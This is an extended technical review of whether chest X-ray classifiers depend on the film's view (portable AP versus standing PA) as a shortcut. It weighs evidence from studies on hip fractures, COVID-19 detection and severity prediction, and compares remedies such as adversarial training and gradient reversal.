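If the patients are the cause of the lower accuracy, the view itself makes no difference. People who cannot stand often have several conditions that look alike on a film. Pneumonia is harder to distinguish from edema with a collapsed lung than from the lungs of a healthy outpatient. But severity can also raise accuracy, because advanced disease is easier to see.

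Complicated patients may also have less reliable labels, which lower the measured AUC even if the classifier works equally well in both views. Let A be the AUC against the true diagnosis, α the share of films labelled diseased that are really healthy, and β the share labelled healthy that are really diseased. If the mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the classifier's score,

measured AUC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (1 − α − β).

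If a classifier has a true AUC of 0.85 in both views, and the error rates α and β are 10% and 2% on PA films, its measured AUC on those films is 0.81. If the rates are 20% and 8% on AP films, its measured AUC there is 0.75. These error rates are invented, but the resulting gap is about equal to the largest AUC gap between views in ChestX-ray14.

| | Shortcut | Poorer images | Harder patients or labels |
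|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at one threshold | False alarms on AP films, missed disease on PA films | More of both errors on AP films | Usually more false alarms on AP films; misses depend on severity |
| AUC within AP films | Unchanged, or lower if the shortcut is uneven | Lower | Usually lower |
| Doctors reading the same films | No similar drop | Similar drop | Similar drop |
| Same patient filmed both ways | Higher score on the AP film | Less accurate on the AP film | No difference |
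| Training with view and disease unrelated | Difference shrinks | Difference remains | Difference remains |

The results by view support more than one explanation. Pereira and colleagues' network detected a much larger share of edema cases on AP films than on PA films, as expected from a shortcut. Both commercial tools in Ankara had lower sensitivity and lower specificity for effusion on portable films, which suggests that the images were poorer or the patients were harder to diagnose.

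*Age prediction using a large chest X-ray dataset* (2019) trained separate networks to predict patients' ages from PA and AP films. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in age on PA films and 86% on AP films. Incorrect labels and a shortcut based on the view are both unlikely to explain this gap, since hospitals rarely record age incorrectly and each network was trained on only one view. The gap could be due to poorer images, illness that hides the signs of age, or a difference in the number of training films.

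### A hip-fracture model tested on matched patients

Researchers can test for shortcuts by choosing healthy test films that resemble the diseased ones in everything except the disease. If a classifier's AUC falls on the matched films, the classifier probably relied on something the researchers matched. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, ran this test on hip films from Mount Sinai, the hospital system in the earlier pneumonia study.

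The dataset contained 23,602 films of 9,024 patients, and 3% of the films showed a fracture according to the radiologists' notes. It also included five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the examination, such as the department, the scanner and the urgency of the order. The models could predict all of these from the film better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself.

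The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the film did not improve it. The researchers then built four test sets, each with the same 207 fracture films and about as many films without a fracture. For the matched sets, they paired each fracture film with the remaining film most similar to it on the chosen variables.

| Variables matched | AUC of the model that used only the film |
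|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that it had predicted fractures indirectly, by recognising which patients were likely to have one and how the hospital had treated them.

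Matching could also lower an AUC by making the comparison harder. An elderly patient who has just fallen probably has a more worn hip than a random patient, and that could cause errors even in a model that detects fractures. To check this, the researchers ran the same kind of test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues developed in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, but the result shows that matching need not lower the AUC of a model that detects the disease.

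The Mount Sinai model was also unusually likely to depend on the scanner. The researchers shrank each film to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and summarised the output in ten numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. A thin fracture line could easily disappear in this process, and the model had only 572 fracture films to learn from. Gale and colleagues' system, by contrast, cropped the film to the hip joint and examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai result therefore shows that a classifier can reach an AUC of 0.78 with no measurable ability to detect the disease, but not how common this is.

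This evidence is relevant to chest films but indirect. The department, the scanner and the urgency of the order can indicate how ill a patient is, just as a portable chest film can. But every hip film was either AP or taken in the frog-leg position, with the knees bent outwards, so the study could not compare AP with PA films. Edema or a large effusion can also fill much of a lung, and is more likely than a fracture line to remain visible when the image is shrunk.

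The hip study also suggests that measuring AUC within one view is not a strict enough test. It matches films only on view, and matching only on age and sex barely changed the result at Mount Sinai. A full test for chest films would match on department, urgency, tubes and severity. Badgeley and colleagues point out that the largest public collections do not record the hospital variables.

Even that test would reveal reliance only on the matched variables. To find out whether AP images are harder to read, researchers would need to compare AP and PA films from patients with equally severe disease. Yayan notes that ChestX-ray14 has no direct measure of severity.

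### AP and PA films of the same patient

Taking both films of the same person within a short time keeps the disease almost constant. In *Recognition of pleural effusion on supine radiographs* (1984), which came close to this for effusion, radiologists compared supine films of 40 patients with standing PA and side-view films taken later. On a standing PA film, 175 to 525 ml of fluid blunts the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs. The same amount made the lower lung noticeably paler on the supine film, and the change increased with the amount of fluid.

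The supine film therefore still contains evidence of a moderate effusion, but less specific evidence. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* warns that doctors may struggle to tell such fluid from shadowing in the lung itself. All 40 patients had an effusion, so the study could not measure how often a pale lower lung would cause a false alarm.

Hospitals seldom take a portable AP film and a PA film of the same patient at nearly the same time, because a patient who can stand for a PA film does not need a portable one. Most pairs in hospital archives come from patients whose condition changed between the two films. *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection* describes 14,043 same-patient pairs from MIMIC-CXR and notes that patients often move from portable AP films to PA films as they improve.

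One task in that study was to tell whether a finding had resolved since the earlier film or had been absent all along. A single film should help little with this, and a model that saw only one film generally did no better than chance. For tubes and other support devices, however, its AUC was 0.65 on pairs in which the view had changed and 0.41 on pairs in which it had not. This is probably because patients often switch from AP to PA films as they recover, which is also when doctors remove tubes. Comparing a classifier's scores on pairs in which the view changed would therefore confuse the effect of the view with the effect of recovery.

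The study found almost no difference of this kind for an enlarged heart. This is little evidence about magnification, because the task concerned changes over time, not whether the heart looked bigger on one film than on the other.

In animal experiments, the researchers cause the injury and choose the machine, so severity doesn't determine which film is taken. *Diagnostic value of portable handheld digital radiography in a beagle model* compares handheld, mobile and conventional X-ray units in dogs with a pneumothorax, an effusion or a rib fracture. Diagnostic accuracy was comparable with all three, even though image quality differed. The machine may therefore matter less than posture, distance and a shallow breath. But results from dogs in an experiment are weak evidence about patients in intensive care.

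A decisive study would take AP and PA films of the same patients within about an hour, use CT to establish the diagnosis, and give both films to doctors and to a classifier. If the doctors were equally accurate on both films but the classifier gave patients without the disease higher disease scores on their AP films than on their PA films, a shortcut would be the natural explanation. The patients would have to be well enough to stand for the PA film, so the study would not cover the sickest people who have portable films.

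### Changing only the view with a generated film

A generative model can produce the missing film artificially. Xing and colleagues built one called RadCF, which takes a real film and estimates what it would have looked like in the other view. An encoder, E, compresses the film x into a smaller set of numbers. A second network, F, has learned to turn random noise into compressed films in many small steps, given the view and the patient's sex, age and effusion status. Running F backwards recovers the noise that corresponds to this particular film. For an AP film,

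u = F⁻¹(E(x); AP, sex, age, effusion).

The noise u should hold whatever those four facts leave out, such as the shape of this patient's ribs. RadCF then runs F forwards from the same noise with only the view changed, and a decoder, D, turns the result into a new film:

x′ = D(F(u; PA, sex, age, effusion)).

The researchers checked the method by passing films through it without editing them, and by changing a feature and then changing it back. Both should return something close to the original film. They also used separate classifiers to judge whether the edit had changed only the view.

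After a change of view, 99.6% of the edited films had the intended view and 94.8% kept the original sex, but only 72.6% kept the original effusion status. After a change of age, 82.7% kept their effusion status. Some of these mismatches must be classifier errors, since the effusion classifiers also made errors on real films. Changing the view also switches the film between the PA and AP effusion classifiers, which could account for part of the ten-point difference between the two edits. The rest may be real changes to the effusion.

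There is good reason to expect such changes, because RadCF receives only four facts about each film, including whether an effusion is present but not its size. If AP films in the training data tend to have larger effusions and more edema, RadCF can learn these as part of what an AP film looks like. Changing the view to PA could then shrink the effusion and reduce the edema. A classifier that lowered its score for the new film would be responding correctly to healthier lungs, but it would appear to be using a shortcut.

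Xing and colleagues acknowledge that films and labels alone cannot rule out this kind of confounding. They also tested how much information remained in the noise u that should have been removed. In one version of the model, a probe could predict the original view from u with an AUC of 0.967. If u were completely separated from the view, the AUC would be 0.5.

The method works better for comparing classifiers. The researchers trained effusion classifiers on ten subsets of ChestX-ray14, in which the share of effusion films that were PA rose from 50% to 95%. Changing the view altered the prediction for 11% of films when that share was 50% and for 47% when it was 95%. The effect of flipping the film or adjusting its contrast, neither of which changes the view, did not rise in this way. The researchers used the same generator throughout, so its errors are unlikely to explain the increase.

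The 11% is harder to interpret. It could come from altered effusions, but that training set also contained the association, with effusion on 9.9% of its AP films and 17.9% of its PA films. The planted association also runs opposite to the one in the full collection. The experiment shows that generated films can expose a strong shortcut, but not how much ordinary classifiers depend on one.

Xing and colleagues measured the gap between the AUCs on real AP and PA films when 50%, 75% and 95% of the effusion films used for training were PA. With no remedy applied, the share of predictions that changed with the view rose from 7% to 25% and then 59%, while the AUC gap was 0.08, 0.06 and 0.08. If the shortcut were the main cause of the lower AUC on AP films, the gap should have changed much more.

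These gaps are averages over five rounds of training and testing, and the last gap varied considerably between rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The researchers also reported only the size of the gaps, not which view had the higher AUC. Still, this is some of the best available evidence that a classifier can depend heavily on the view without that dependence causing the difference in its AUC between views.

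### How accurately do doctors read portable films?

If doctors also do worse on AP films, a shortcut learned from training data is unlikely to be the only cause of a network's lower accuracy. However, doctors know that bedside patients are sicker, and may be quicker to report disease on an AP film. That would raise their sensitivity and their false alarms, so a fair comparison has to consider both together.

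*The efficacy of chest radiographs in detecting parapneumonic effusions* compares specialists' accuracy on AP and PA films in 61 hospital patients with pneumonia and fluid around a lung. Each patient had a CT scan within 24 hours of the film, and three lung specialists judged each side of the chest separately. Sensitivity was 78.4% on AP films and 82.1% on PA films, and specificity was 76.4% and 81.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant in this small study. If the specialists' impressions were normally distributed with equal variance, these figures correspond to AUCs of about 0.86 and 0.90. This gap is close to that between Xing and colleagues' separate AP and PA classifiers on ChestX-ray14.

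Posture had a similarly small effect in *Diagnostic accuracy and added value of dynamic chest radiography*, a study of blood clots in the lungs. Readers who had a moving X-ray sequence as well as the ordinary film achieved an AUC of 0.85 for standing patients and 0.80 for supine ones, a difference that could also be due to chance. In Munich, doctors' AUC for effusion dropped much more, but different doctors had read the two groups of films.

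Other studies measure doctors' accuracy on bedside patients without a PA group for comparison. *Diagnostic Value of Chest Radiographs in Bedridden Patients Suspected of Having Pneumonia* (Esayag, Nikitin and colleagues, 2010) used CT as the reference. A later summary, *Don’t Count on a Normal Chest Radiograph to Rule Out Pneumonia* (2014), gives a sensitivity of 65%, a specificity of 93% and an overall accuracy of 69% for the 58 patients, with 83% of positive readings correct. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because with that sensitivity and specificity, 69% accuracy would require 86% of the patients to have pneumonia, while 83% correct positive readings would require about 34%.

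How hard a film is to read depends partly on the disease, even among patients who are all too ill to stand. *Agreement between chest radiograph and computed tomography* covers ventilated patients with suspected acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which inflammation fills the lungs with fluid. Intensive care doctors reading the films had a sensitivity of 78% to 80% and a specificity of 54% to 76% against CT. They missed up to 46% of cases in which the disease affected only part of the lungs, but about 10% of those in which CT showed it in all four quadrants. Sensitivity could therefore be higher in a group of AP patients with extensive disease than in a group of PA patients with mild disease, even if every AP image were harder to read.

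How accurately doctors read films cannot fully show whether the image or the patient lowers accuracy, because frailty affects both. *Detection failure rate of chest radiography* examines pneumonia that doctors missed on films but could see on CT in patients from nursing homes and other long-term care. It suggests that films may be less accurate for people with poor physical function, who are also the most likely to have their film taken in bed.

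## Is the view a fair clue when the target is severity or outcome?

Letting a model use the view is easier to justify when it predicts who will need a ventilator than when it detects pneumonia. Whether patients can stand is part of what doctors mean by how ill they are, and a bedside film usually means that staff thought the patient could not stand or travel. The view can therefore be a fair clue for a forecast, but it is much less useful as advice to the doctor who ordered the bedside film, who already knows why it was needed.

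The case is also weaker if "severity" means how much of the lung looks diseased. Two patients with equally cloudy lungs should get the same grade, even if one needed a bedside film because of a broken hip.

### A clue that may hold across hospitals

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied shortcuts in films of 1,296 patients whose lungs were failing to supply enough oxygen. They point out that learning an association from the training data may make a model more accurate if the association also holds in other hospitals, as the link between old age and pneumonia does. The link between bedside films and illness is probably another such association.

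Their only experiment on how an image is produced tested an artificial difference instead of the view. They blurred every film with one of two filters. The choice of filter matched the diagnosis of heart failure perfectly in the training films and was unrelated to it in the test films. Accuracy fell significantly when the filters were easy or moderately easy to tell apart (AUCs of 0.98 and 0.85). The view is at least as easy to recognise as the easier pair of filters. But a filter has nothing to do with illness, so the experiment is a better model of a hospital's image processing than of its decision to send a mobile X-ray unit.

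Models that use hospital records instead of images provide closer evidence that staff decisions can improve a forecast. *Preserving Informative Presence* describes an early-warning model for hospital patients that used age and five vital signs. Adding whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised its AUC from 0.831 to 0.849. The gain is small but well outside the margin of error. Ordering a bedside film is a similar decision, so knowing that one was ordered could plausibly help in a similar way.

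### A judgement the doctors have already made

Zech and colleagues noted that a model that relies on whether a film was taken at the bedside may have limited clinical use, even if it works well at other hospitals. A doctor who has just requested a bedside film learns little from a high score that reflects that request.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well models could predict outcomes from such information, using 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The models received each patient's basic details and a list of first-day hospital charges for items such as tests, drugs and procedures, but no test results. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for published models that used full medical records. For a long stay, the AUCs were 0.82 and 0.86. The comparison is rough because the published models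 came from only two hospitals and had more hours of data per patient. Still, most of the accuracy was available from what staff had chosen to do.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how this can mislead. A doctor orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition, and the normal result reassures her, but the model still predicts a high risk because she ordered the test. If she then investigates further to find the reason for the prediction, she is only following up her own earlier suspicion. The same could happen with a bedside film that turns out to be clear.

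A manager forecasting how many intensive care beds the hospital will need tomorrow can use an accurate total wherever the information came from. The source matters a great deal to a doctor deciding about one patient, because she needs information she does not already have.

The forecast also depends on why staff use mobile units. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will later need intensive care, and that 80 of them and 180 of the other 900 have bedside films under ordinary practice. The table shows what happens if the hospital also starts using mobile units for infection control. All the figures are invented.

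| Use of mobile units | Risk after a bedside film | Risk after a PA film | AUC of the view alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for patients who cannot stand | 31% | 2.7% | 0.80 |
| Also for half of those who can stand | 14% | 2.7% | 0.65 |
| For everyone | 10% | – | 0.50 |

In the second row, a model that had learned the old risk would predict twice the actual risk for bedside patients. Even under ordinary practice, 20 of the 100 patients who will need intensive care were well enough to stand for a PA film. A warning would be most useful for these patients, but a model that relies on the view gives them its lowest scores.

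### What happened with COVID-19

During the pandemic, many hospitals used mobile units to take chest films at the bedside, so that infectious patients did not have to pass through the radiology department. This weakened the link between bedside films and severe illness, but it also linked them to COVID-19, because staff were more likely to send a mobile unit when they suspected the infection. A classifier meant to detect COVID-19 could therefore end up detecting which patients staff suspected of having it.

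The way researchers assembled their data made the problem worse. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that many early detectors were trained on COVID-19 films from one source and other films from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. To recreate this kind of training data, they combined ChestX-ray14 with 408 COVID-19 films gathered mostly from publications and websites. The COVID-19 films came from the international collection in which AP films were more likely than PA films to be of intensive care patients.

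The resulting classifiers lost about half their predictive performance on films from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Heatmaps highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not normally use to look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues attributed this to differences in view and patient positioning. They tested positioning by moving the shoulders and collarbones on a COVID-19-negative film to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear on the positive films. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold, far more than when they moved random patches of the same size.

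The evidence about the view is less direct because moving one piece of a PA film can't turn it into an AP film. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise the view at new hospitals, so an external test may not expose this shortcut. They excluded supine AP films, so their results cover PA and upright AP films but not films of the sickest bedside patients.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, give the most explicit warning about severity. They reviewed 61 studies of COVID-19 models for chest X-rays or CT and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. They warned that algorithms might associate severe disease with the view instead of with anything visible in the lungs, because immobile patients have AP films, but they did not measure this effect. They also cite an experiment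 by Maguolo and colleagues, who removed the lungs from the images and could still "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

Readers often cannot check individual studies for such effects. *The Performance of Deep Neural Networks in Differentiating Chest X-Rays* reports an accuracy of 94.28% for a detector developed with only 50 COVID-19 films, and acknowledges that the researchers did not separate portable from standard films or AP from PA. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) looks for confounding, using 655 COVID-19 films and 1,069 films of other pneumonias from before the pandemic. The older films cannot show COVID-19, so their labels are more reliable. But they also predate any change in how hospitals used mobile units, and that alone could make the view differ between the groups.

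### The machine as well as the view

A classifier may also recognise a bedside film by the machine that took it. In the emergency department described in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, one fixed Siemens unit took the PA films, with patients upright, and a mobile Carestream unit took the AP films, with patients supine. A model trained there could learn to associate the look of Carestream images with illness, and that association might not hold at another hospital.

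Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, show how much the X-ray machine can matter. They trained a COVID-19 detector on 300 films from a Fujifilm machine at one Spanish hospital. Half of the films from each machine showed COVID-19, so knowing which machine took a film could not help predict its label.

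| Test films | Fall in AUC from the original hospital and machine |
|---|---|
| Second hospital, same Fujifilm model | 0.10 |
| Second hospital, Carestream machine | 0.19 |
| Second hospital, General Electric machine | 0.34, to chance level |

The network's internal features also grouped the films by manufacturer rather than by whether the patient had COVID-19, even after the researchers cropped the images to the centre.

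Because the researchers had balanced the labels, a shortcut from machine to diagnosis cannot explain these losses, and the images themselves must have changed. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the detector's response function, which converts the amount of radiation into brightness and was logarithmic for Fujifilm and Carestream but linear for General Electric. That is plausible, but the General Electric machine also processed its images differently, and each test set had only 94 films. The study covers detection, not severity, and gives no results by view. Still, it suggests that a severity model could fail when a hospital replaces its mobile units, even if the same kinds of patients still have bedside films.

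### Predicting oxygen, ventilation and death

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022) addressed severity more directly in *Prediction of oxygen requirement in patients with COVID-19*. They first trained a network on 241,723 pre-pandemic films to recognise 20 findings, then tested it on 1,000 PA and 1,000 AP films labelled by three radiologists. The average AUC was 0.947 on PA films and 0.909 on AP films. For pneumonia, it was 0.904 on PA films and 0.805 on AP films.

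Chung and colleagues then used the network's scores for seven of the findings to predict how much oxygen emergency patients with COVID-19 would need 24 and 72 hours later. A second version of the model also used eight clinical facts, such as age, breathing rate and the oxygen the patient was already receiving. The view was not an input, but it could still have influenced the predictions through the seven scores, since even a single pneumonia score can reveal the view. They did not report the oxygen predictions separately for AP and PA films, so the size of any influence is unknown.

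At 24 hours, the model's accuracy was 95.3% for high-flow oxygen and 93.4% for mechanical ventilation, but these figures do not establish whether it was useful. Only 15 of the 365 test patients were in the high-flow oxygen group and 17 in the ventilation group, so predicting that nobody would need either treatment would have been right 95.9% and 95.3% of the time.

Sensitivity is more informative. The model identified 10 of the 17 patients who were on a ventilator at 24 hours when it had the film alone, and 13 when it also had the clinical facts. Specificity was about 90% in both cases. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers appear to have chosen the thresholds on the test patients. The best predictor of a low oxygen need at 24 hours was a low oxygen need on arrival, which the staff already knew. The findings on the film mattered more for predicting a high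 need at 72 hours, and the model may have added useful information there.

Some studies avoid the problem by including only patients who had portable films. Duanmu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning of longitudinal chest X-ray and clinical variables*, predicted death and time on a ventilator from repeated portable films of 186 ventilated patients, 76 of whom died. Nakashima, Uchiyama and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of COVID‐19 patients in danger of death using radiomic features*, predicted death from portable films of 100 patients, only ten of whom died. Because every patient in both studies had portable films, a model cannot use the view to tell who survived. For the same reason, neither study can show how a model would perform on patients who walk in.

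Image quality still varies among portable films. *Deep learning of chest X-rays can predict mechanical ventilation outcome* describes a model for COVID-19 patients already in intensive care. The model's AUC was 0.08 higher on the better-quality images. A severity model can therefore be least reliable for patients who are hard to position, even when the view doesn't help it predict severity.

### Does the model add anything once the view is known?

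This question applies to any published model of severity or outcome. *Mortality Prediction from Patient’s First Day PAAC Radiograph* cites a model that predicts death within 30 days of pneumonia from a chest film with an AUC of 0.80. The view alone reaches the same AUC in the first row of the invented example above.

The same example shows how little a respectable pooled AUC can guarantee. In 64% of the pairs, the patient who will need intensive care has the AP film and the other patient has the PA film. In 32%, both films have the same view. If a model ranks every AP film above every PA film, and its AUC within each view is w, then

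pooled AUC = 0.64 + 0.32 × w.

A model that is no better than chance within each view (w = 0.5) has an overall AUC of 0.80, and one with a poor within-view AUC of 0.60 has an overall AUC of 0.83. Sorting the films by the view recorded in their files would do nearly as well without a classifier.

The direct test is to fit two formulas to the outcomes of new patients. One predicts the outcome from the view alone, and the other adds the model's score:

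log odds of the outcome = α + β × view + γ × score.

If γ is close to zero, the score adds nothing beyond the view. If γ is clearly positive, the score adds something, but it may reflect tubes or whether the patient was lying flat or half sitting, rather than the state of the lungs. A stricter test therefore includes everything the staff already know in the first formula, such as the patient's oxygen supply and department. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues likewise argue that a model should beat predictions based on doctors' actions before anyone claims that it can guide doctors. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* takes a similar approach with blood tests, measuring separately how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

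The PA films need a separate check, because a model can add information about bedside patients and still miss the ill patient who walked in. For Chung and colleagues' model, the check would be whether, among test patients with PA films, those who later needed a ventilator had scored higher than the rest. There were 17 ventilated patients at 24 hours across both views, so probably too few had PA films to tell.

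## Can dependence on the view be removed, and what does that cost?

Researchers can make a classifier's scores depend much less on the view, but this usually lowers pooled AUC by a few hundredths. Part of that drop occurs because the classifier no longer gains from the shortcut. The two main studies did not report AUC by view, so it is largely unknown whether the classifier then detects disease better or worse within each view. Simpler remedies, such as a separate threshold for each view, need no retraining but require a reliable record of which films are AP.

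### Training against a network that guesses the view

Janizek and colleagues turned their test for dependence on the view into a training method. The test used a small network, called the adversary, to predict the view from the pneumonia score alone. In adversarial training, the classifier learns to detect pneumonia while preventing the adversary from predicting the view.

They first trained the classifier on CheXpert in the usual way. For a film x with labels y, its loss is

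L(classifier) = average of −log p(y | x),

which is small when the classifier gives the correct labels a high probability. They then held the classifier fixed and trained the adversary, a network with three hidden layers of 32 units. From a film's pneumonia score s, it estimates the probability of each view v, and its loss is

L(adversary) = average of −log p(v | s).

After that, the updates alternate. The adversary trains on every film once while the classifier stays fixed. The classifier then makes one small update, based on a single batch of films, to reduce

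L(classifier) − λ × L(adversary).

Because of the minus sign, the classifier's loss falls when the adversary does badly. λ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy, and Janizek and colleagues set it to 1. The adversary then trains on all the films again, and the cycle repeats until it can no longer predict the view from the score.

The adversary needs far more training than the classifier at each turn. Otherwise the classifier could evade an out-of-date adversary by reversing the pattern, for example by giving AP films the scores that PA films used to have. The scores would still depend on the view, and a retrained adversary would detect the new pattern at once.

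The method needs view labels only during training and uses no films from the hospital where the classifier will be used. It constrains only the pneumonia score, so the scores for the other twelve labels can still depend on the view.

After adversarial training, a network could not predict the view from the pneumonia score better than chance. The classifier's features also changed, although the method did not require this. The correlation between the weights for the view and those for any abnormality fell from about 0.20 in the standard classifier to 0.008.

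### Five classifiers at Stanford and in Boston

Janizek and colleagues compared this method with standard training and three older remedies. They trained each version three times on CheXpert, then tested it on new CheXpert films and on MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the average AUC for pneumonia and the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Training method | CheXpert (Stanford) | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) |
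|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.791 ± 0.016 | 0.703 ± 0.016 |
| Adversarial | 0.747 ± 0.013 | 0.739 ± 0.001 |
| View as an extra input | 0.793 ± 0.008 | 0.715 ± 0.016 |
| Matching | 0.684 ± 0.036 | 0.689 ± 0.024 |
| Instance weighting | 0.685 ± 0.049 | 0.648 ± 0.038 |

Adversarial training lowered the AUC at Stanford by 0.044 and raised it in Boston by 0.036, nearly closing the gap between the two hospitals. The Boston result is more reliable because it comes from about 250,000 films. The Stanford test set had only 100 films with pneumonia, which gives each AUC there a margin of error of at least ±0.05. However, all the classifiers were tested on the same films, so the differences between their AUCs are more reliable than that margin suggests.

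The gain in Boston seems to have come from removing the score's dependence on the view, not from adversarial training in general. When the researchers used adversarial training to make the pneumonia score independent of age instead, the AUC in Boston was 0.695, slightly below the standard classifier's.

The third method adds the recorded view to the features that enter the final layer. Ideally, the weight on this input absorbs the effect of the view, and the other features carry only signs of disease. At the new hospital, the researchers set the input to its average value for every film so it could not affect the ranking. But the other features still encode the view, and the final layer can still use that information. This may be why the method gained only 0.012 in Boston, less than the spread between runs.

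Matching removes films until pneumonia is equally common in both views. In CheXpert, this meant discarding 77,117 AP films without pneumonia, about 40% of the frontal films. The network could have learned from these what a bedside film without pneumonia looks like. They also carried labels for other findings, and Janizek and colleagues had found that training on those labels improved pneumonia detection considerably.

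Instance weighting keeps every film but changes how often training uses it, in proportion to

P(y) / P(y | v),

the overall rate of the film's pneumonia label divided by the rate of that label in its view. With the CheXpert rates, a PA film with pneumonia gets a weight of about 0.6, an AP film with pneumonia about 1.1, and all other films about 1. It is hard to see why such a mild change would lower the AUC at Stanford by 0.106. The runs also varied more than with any other method, so unstable training is a likely reason. The result is therefore weak evidence against weighting as such.

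The drop in AUC at Stanford after adversarial training also needs an explanation. Janizek and colleagues expected some loss because the pneumonia label partly reflects clinical information, which the view can indicate. However, the view alone predicts pneumonia in CheXpert with an AUC of only 0.55. If the information it provides doesn't overlap with what the lungs show, a classifier with an AUC of 0.79 should lose less than 0.01 when it can no longer use the view.

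The rest of the 0.044 could be due to chance or to the instability of adversarial training. The adversary may also have penalised useful features that are more common in one view, such as signs of severe disease.

### When disease really is more common in one view

Adversarial training is meant to make a classifier's scores marginally independent of the view, but even a perfect detector's scores depend on the view when disease rates differ between AP and PA films. The loss in accuracy from enforcing independence depends on how much the rates differ. Suppose we replace each film's score from a perfect detector with the share of same-view films that it outranks. The AUC within each view is still 1, and the new score is independent of the view, but any threshold now flags the same share of AP and PA films. In the RSNA set, 41% of AP films and 10% of PA films had a suspicious opacity. At those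 rates, catching every diseased AP film means flagging 41% of PA films too, which produces 31 false alarms per 100 PA films. The pooled AUC falls from 1 to about 0.94.

In CheXpert, pneumonia is labeled on 2.1% of AP films and 3.9% of PA films. At those rates, the same calculation gives fewer than two false alarms per 100 AP films, and the pooled AUC hardly changes. Janizek and colleagues therefore tested their method in a case where equal distributions do little damage. For edema or RSNA-style opacities, a smaller λ would reduce the damage but leave more of the dependence on the view.

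CheXpert was also favourable because a classifier trained on it can learn that pneumonia goes with PA films, the reverse of the pattern in ChestX-ray14. Removing that association is likely to help at a hospital where it doesn't hold. A classifier trained on ChestX-ray14 would learn that AP films go with disease, which is true in many hospitals, so removing the view might lower its pooled AUC at a new hospital as well as at the original one.

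The version of MIMIC-CXR that Janizek and colleagues used did not record the view, so they could not report the Boston results separately for AP and PA films. The gain of 0.036 may come from better detection within each view or only from better ranking of AP films against PA films.

### Gradient reversal with the disease labels known

Pereira and colleagues designed a method that allows for different disease rates. It acts on the features instead of the score. In their standard network for ChestX-ray14, an output for the view could read the shared features without changing them. In the new version, the view output still learns to recognise the view, but its gradient changes sign before reaching the shared layers. Those layers therefore move in the direction that makes the view harder to recognise. The full loss is

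L = L(disease) + L(view), for training the two outputs,
L = L(disease) − L(view), for training the shared layers.

Both parts train simultaneously. The learning rate for the reversed gradient is a tenth of the rate for the other gradients, so the network learns about disease faster than it loses information about the view.

During training, the view output also receives the film's true disease labels. If a film shows edema, the output can predict from the label alone that the film is probably AP. Evidence of edema in the features then adds little to that prediction, so the reversed gradient does little to remove it. The gradient acts mainly on signs of the view that the labels don't explain, which makes the training goal close to conditional independence between the features and the view, given the labels.

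The average gap in sensitivity between AP and PA films fell from 18.2 to 9.7 percentage points, while the average AUC fell only from 84.6% to 83.7%. The results differed greatly between findings.

| Finding | Sensitivity gap, standard | Sensitivity gap, reversal | Pooled AUC, standard | Pooled AUC, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 39 points | 31 points | 0.725 | 0.718 |
| Edema | 38 points | 13 points | 0.905 | 0.876 |
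| Consolidation | 34 points | 17 points | 0.812 | 0.797 |
| Fibrosis | 32 points | 6 points | 0.823 | 0.799 |
| Hernia | 28 points | 3 points | 0.903 | 0.906 |
| Pneumonia | 24 points | 24 points | 0.769 | 0.766 |
| Pleural effusion | 2 points | 2 points | 0.888 | 0.885 |

For edema, sensitivity rose from 52% to 69% on PA films and fell from 90% to 82% on AP films. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average score for films with edema was 1.2 higher on AP films than on PA films before the change and 0.4 higher after it. If healthy films had the same gap between views, shrinking it by that much would lower the pooled AUC from 0.905 to about 0.88, even if the network recognised edema as well as before within each view. The measured AUC was 0.876, so most of the apparent loss may come from the network relying less on the view.

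The pneumonia gap did not change, possibly because patients who need a bedside film have more extensive pneumonia. Rarity does not obviously explain it, because hernia is rarer and its gap almost disappeared. The hernia result is uncertain, however, because only about 33 AP films show a hernia.

Average sensitivity rose in both views, from 74.8% to 77.5% on AP films and from 71.7% to 72.6% on PA films. Since the AUC fell, the extra detections probably came with more false alarms. Pereira and colleagues report no specificities, so the effect on healthy bedside patients is unknown.

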